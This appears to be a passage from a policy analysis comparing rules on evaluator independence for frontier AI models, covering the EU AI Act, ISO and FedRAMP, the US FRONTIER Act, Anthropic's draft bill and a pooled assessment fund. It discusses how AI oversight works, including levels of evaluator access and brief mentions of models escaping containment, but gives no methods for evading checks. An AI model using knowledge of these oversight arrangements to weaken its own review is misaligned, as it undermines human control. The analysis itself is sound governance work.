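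Banning evaluators in which a competitor holds any stake might exclude some of the few firms skilled enough to do this work. The forum could instead bar evaluators that a competitor controls, or in which it owns more than, say, 10%. Meta's 49% stake would then disqualify Scale from evaluating GPT under AEF-1, and Goodfire would have to disclose enough about Anthropic's stake to show that it was below the limit.

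## Rules on who may assess whom

AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators fill in its checklist themselves. A law can go further by making a review invalid if the reviewer has a conflict of interest. The European Union has such a law for some AI systems, and members of Congress have proposed one for frontier models.

An invented case makes these rules easier to compare. Suppose Anthropic needs an outside assessor to red-team Claude and hires Promptfoo, OpenAI's subsidiary.

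### Certifying high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Before they can sell some of these systems, the makers must get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, sets out who qualifies:

- A notified body must be independent of the system's maker, of the maker's competitors, and of other businesses with an economic interest in the system, such as its importer.
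- The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems.
- They may not do anything that might conflict with their independence as certifiers. The article mentions consultancy in particular.

The rules make an exception for ordinary use. A notified body could control the doors to its laboratory with a face-recognition system it had certified, if it needed the system for its work.

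Sarbanes-Oxley restricts what an auditor may sell to its client, but Article 31 of the EU AI Act also covers ties to the client's competitors. This makes sense for AI, because many of the best model testers work for companies that make competing models. Article 31 also bans consultancy, though a notified body could probably still advise a company on subjects unrelated to the systems it certifies.

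Article 31 also has a limited reach, because most high-risk systems never go to a notified body. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Outside biometrics, the makers assess these systems themselves. A company that sells software for scoring loan applicants, for example, must meet the high-risk rules but can do the review itself. Even a maker of biometric systems can avoid a notified body if it fully follows official European standards. Notified bodies matter more for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

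The EU has also postponed the rules for the systems themselves. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the law moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products start on August 2, 2028. Article 31 has applied since August 2025, so testing organisations have time to win approval before anyone needs their certificates. The new law also lets them apply once for approval under both the AI Act and related product laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This should bring more of them into the market.

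### What the EU asks of frontier developers

GPT, Claude and Gemini fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models. No notified body certifies these models. If a model could pose serious, large-scale risks, its developer must evaluate it, and the Commission can also test it or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties.

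Signatories to the code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of evaluators, but a developer might also find nobody because it offered unattractive terms.

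Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's tests without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a similar promise in the agreement they never signed.

The code is vaguer about how much evaluators get to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose three levels:

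| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the model questions and read its answers, with little background information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each word, and get substantial information about it | A model that is significantly more capable than the last |
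| 3 | Examine everything inside the model, retrain it, and get comprehensive information about it | A very large jump in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

More access helps evaluators find dangers they would otherwise miss and keeps them from reporting dangers that aren't there. It also makes it more important that the evaluator is independent of the developer's competitors. At level 1, Promptfoo, an OpenAI subsidiary, would learn little about Claude that a paying customer could not. At level 2, it might work out Claude's size and design from the probabilities, a risk that Charnock and colleagues mention. At level 3, it would have some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

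Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run tests without copying the model. These measures protect documents and files better than the know-how that Goodfire's researchers might carry between developers.

### Separating certification from advice

Older certification schemes focus on self-review. The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs organisations that certify management systems, the procedures a company uses to control things such as quality or security. A certifier may not sell advice on management systems to anyone. If a related company has advised a client, the standard's recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ended before certifying that client. The same period applies to anyone who advised the client before joining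 the certifier, and to a certifier that carried out the client's internal audits.

If a consulting firm finished helping a hospital write its procedures for using AI in March 2027, a certifier with the same owner could not certify those procedures until March 2029. General training is an exception, so the certifier's staff may teach a course on what the standard requires, but they may not tell a particular client how to meet it.

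ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, builds on these rules and adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including knowledge of AI. The certificates show only that a company has procedures for managing AI, which it may have even if nobody has ever tried to break its model.

Under FedRAMP, the US programme for checking cloud services that federal agencies use, cloud providers hire accredited assessors. An assessor may advise some providers and assess others, but after advising a provider it must wait, again usually for two years, before assessing that provider's service.

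The FedRAMP approach keeps more firms in the market, because a company that earns most of its money from advice can still do some assessments. But two firms could regularly assess each other's advisory clients, which would give each a reason to judge the other's work leniently. ISO's broader ban avoids this risk.

### Federal proposals in the United States

The main proposal in Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It has different rules for developers of different sizes:

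| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required review | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |
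| Who may do it | Any competent third party, provided that neither company has a financial interest in the other | For the continuing assessment, a verifier with a licence from the Commerce Department |

An earlier draft would have required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would have to report its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. It would lose the licence if a later change compromised its independence, or if it had approved a developer's inadequate safeguards without warning about the problem. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conditions, so a licensed firm could not subcontract work to a developer's subsidiary.

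The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get bad findings softened first. The department could also order another assessment to try to reproduce a finding, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

Two features of the bill could weaken verifiers' independence. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, so a verifier would have a reason to please its client. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. DeFond and colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits helped keep accounting auditors honest, and the bill would remove most of that fear. Without some protection, though, few firms might be willing to approve the safeguards on a model that could cause a billion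 dollars of damage.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would not need a licence, but they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act.

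Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Something similar happened in Gujarat, even though the state had rules for its auditors.

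Anthropic's draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold, and adds a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Hashim also praised the draft's rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's existing policy framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to become law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws but has not committed to adding a licence for evaluators.

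Anthropic, which would have to hire an evaluator, proposed that nobody should check the evaluator's qualifications. Companies often suggest laws to Congress, but if Congress used this wording, Anthropic would have helped to set the standard for its own reviewers.

### The White House accord and state laws

The White House has preferred to let the industry regulate itself, as Curi reported in September. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework in which some developers share models with the government before release, and the government assesses the risks to national security and cybersecurity. The government sells no competing model, but it is a large customer of the same companies.

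The White House accord is an agreement rather than a statute. The best public evidence of how it works in practice is OpenAI's pilot, in which OpenAI chose the four embedded assessors and negotiated the terms with them.

California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to FPF, Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors, but it does not license those auditors. Virginia considered licensing auditors but ordered a study of the idea instead.

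The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Anthropic draft would also override state rules on outside evaluation. Developers would then follow one set of rules instead of several, but Illinois could not require stricter audits if the federal ones proved too lenient.

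### A fund that pays the assessors

All these rules let the developer pay its assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

In their example, each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. A company that invested $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that invested $100 billion would pay $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million would buy 16 to 33 basic audits, though more thorough reviews would cost much more.

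An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who was qualified to assess developers, approve methods, and move assessors to a different developer after a set period. Assessors could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

An assessor would then have less reason to please the developer under review, because that developer could not hire or dismiss the assessor. But unlike the Gujarat trial, the proposal includes no repeat tests to catch careless work.

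The developers as a group could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to recruit the fund's founding members and provide its initial money. If the founding members helped decide which assessors were qualified, they could keep out one that all of them found too strict. A voluntary fund would also struggle to make a developer grant enough access, since the developer could threaten to stop paying.

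Congress could solve the second problem by making the payments compulsory. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A larger fee could pay the licensed verifiers too, and the Commerce Department could assign them.

### Could OpenAI's subsidiary assess Claude?

The rules give different answers when Anthropic hires Promptfoo to assess Claude:

| Rule | Could Promptfoo do it? | Reason |
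|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | No, but the article does not apply to Claude | Promptfoo's owner competes with Anthropic |
| EU code of practice | Probably | The code mainly asks whether the evaluator is independent of the developer under review |
| ISO and FedRAMP | Not clearly barred, though neither scheme covers red-teaming a model | They have a general duty of impartiality, but their waiting periods are about earlier advice |
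| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Possibly | Neither Promptfoo nor Anthropic is known to have a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | No | A developer's subsidiary is not independent of the AI industry |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably | Promptfoo could certify itself |
| White House accord | Unclear | OpenAI accepted Goodfire despite Anthropic's investment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | No regulator licenses the auditors, so much depends on what "independent" means |
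| Pooled fund | Depends on the fund | The proposal's suggested criteria are a record of red-teaming and good security |

If OpenAI reviewed Claude directly, without using a subsidiary, most of the answers would be the same.

The FRONTIER Act's rules on who may assess whom are inconsistent, which looks like an oversight. Its rule for yearly audits, like AEF-1, covers financial ties between the auditor and the developer but not a competitor's control of the auditor. Congress could close this gap by adding competitor control to the audit rule.

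The bill's wording is also unclear about subsidiaries. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, so Microsoft could not do Anthropic's yearly audit. If Microsoft owned a testing company, that company might argue that it had no financial interest of its own. The bill defines "affiliate" elsewhere but does not use the word in this rule.

Anthropic would probably never choose Promptfoo, because it would expect a harsh report and a leak of its secrets. The greater danger is that two developers' subsidiaries would review each other's models leniently. A ban on assessors controlled by a competitor would prevent that too.

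### Whether a ban would leave less testing

The best argument against strict rules is that there are already too few outside testers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports licensed verifiers, acknowledges that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo and Transluce. A law that excluded some of the most skilled people might replace a biased review with a poor one, or with none.

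Apollo's pilot at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much labour assessments might require. Six people worked on it for four months, a total of 24 person-months. If five very large developers each needed two assessments of that size a year, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. But the pilot was narrow. If a full assessment took ten times as much work, assessing the five developers would take 200 people, all with rare skills and acceptable ties to the industry.

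The testers who already do this work are short of time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection to the model, which limits how many questions they can send, so they can't run every test they think of. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

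Evaluators are also short of money. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, got a request for a harder test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to compete with foreign governments to buy such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, expects outside evaluators to be short of resources.

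Allowing competitors' subsidiaries to act as official assessors would do little to solve these problems. Developers decide how much time and access outsiders get. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tests are short and access is limited because testers depend on the companies' goodwill. A developer would probably give a rival's subsidiary even less time and access. A legal right of access, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help existing testers more.

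A narrow ban would exclude few assessors. METR, Apollo and Transluce are not known to belong to any developer. Promptfoo could not officially review its owner's competitors, but it could still sell them its tools. Developers could also keep testing each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but the results would not count as the independent review that the law required.

The shortage of experts is a much stronger argument against broad rules. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry" but doesn't define how much contact is too much. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but it recently hired someone from Anthropic. One of the outside investigators who led its inquiry into an OpenAI security breach is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A regulator that disqualified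 everyone with such ties might have to reject many of the people who know the subject best.

Regulators could apply rules on personal ties to individuals rather than whole organisations. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often hold shares that they cannot sell for a while. An employee with OpenAI shares could work on other assignments and stay away from OpenAI and its competitors until they no longer held the shares. The assessor's other staff could still review those companies, which a ban on the whole organisation would prevent.

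Lawmakers can also delay the requirement instead of lowering the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed verifier would start at least a year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence. Congress's auditors would then report every year on how many verifiers there were and whether they were independent enough. The disadvantage is that the most powerful models might go without this review for several years.

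A shortage can also leave several developers dependent on the same tester. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that all three companies had used one testing supplier in connection with security incidents. The independence rules might not prevent this, because an honest supplier that belongs to no developer can still make the same mistake for every client. A regulator that licensed assessors could at least track who worked for whom and ask one of the developers to use a different assessor.
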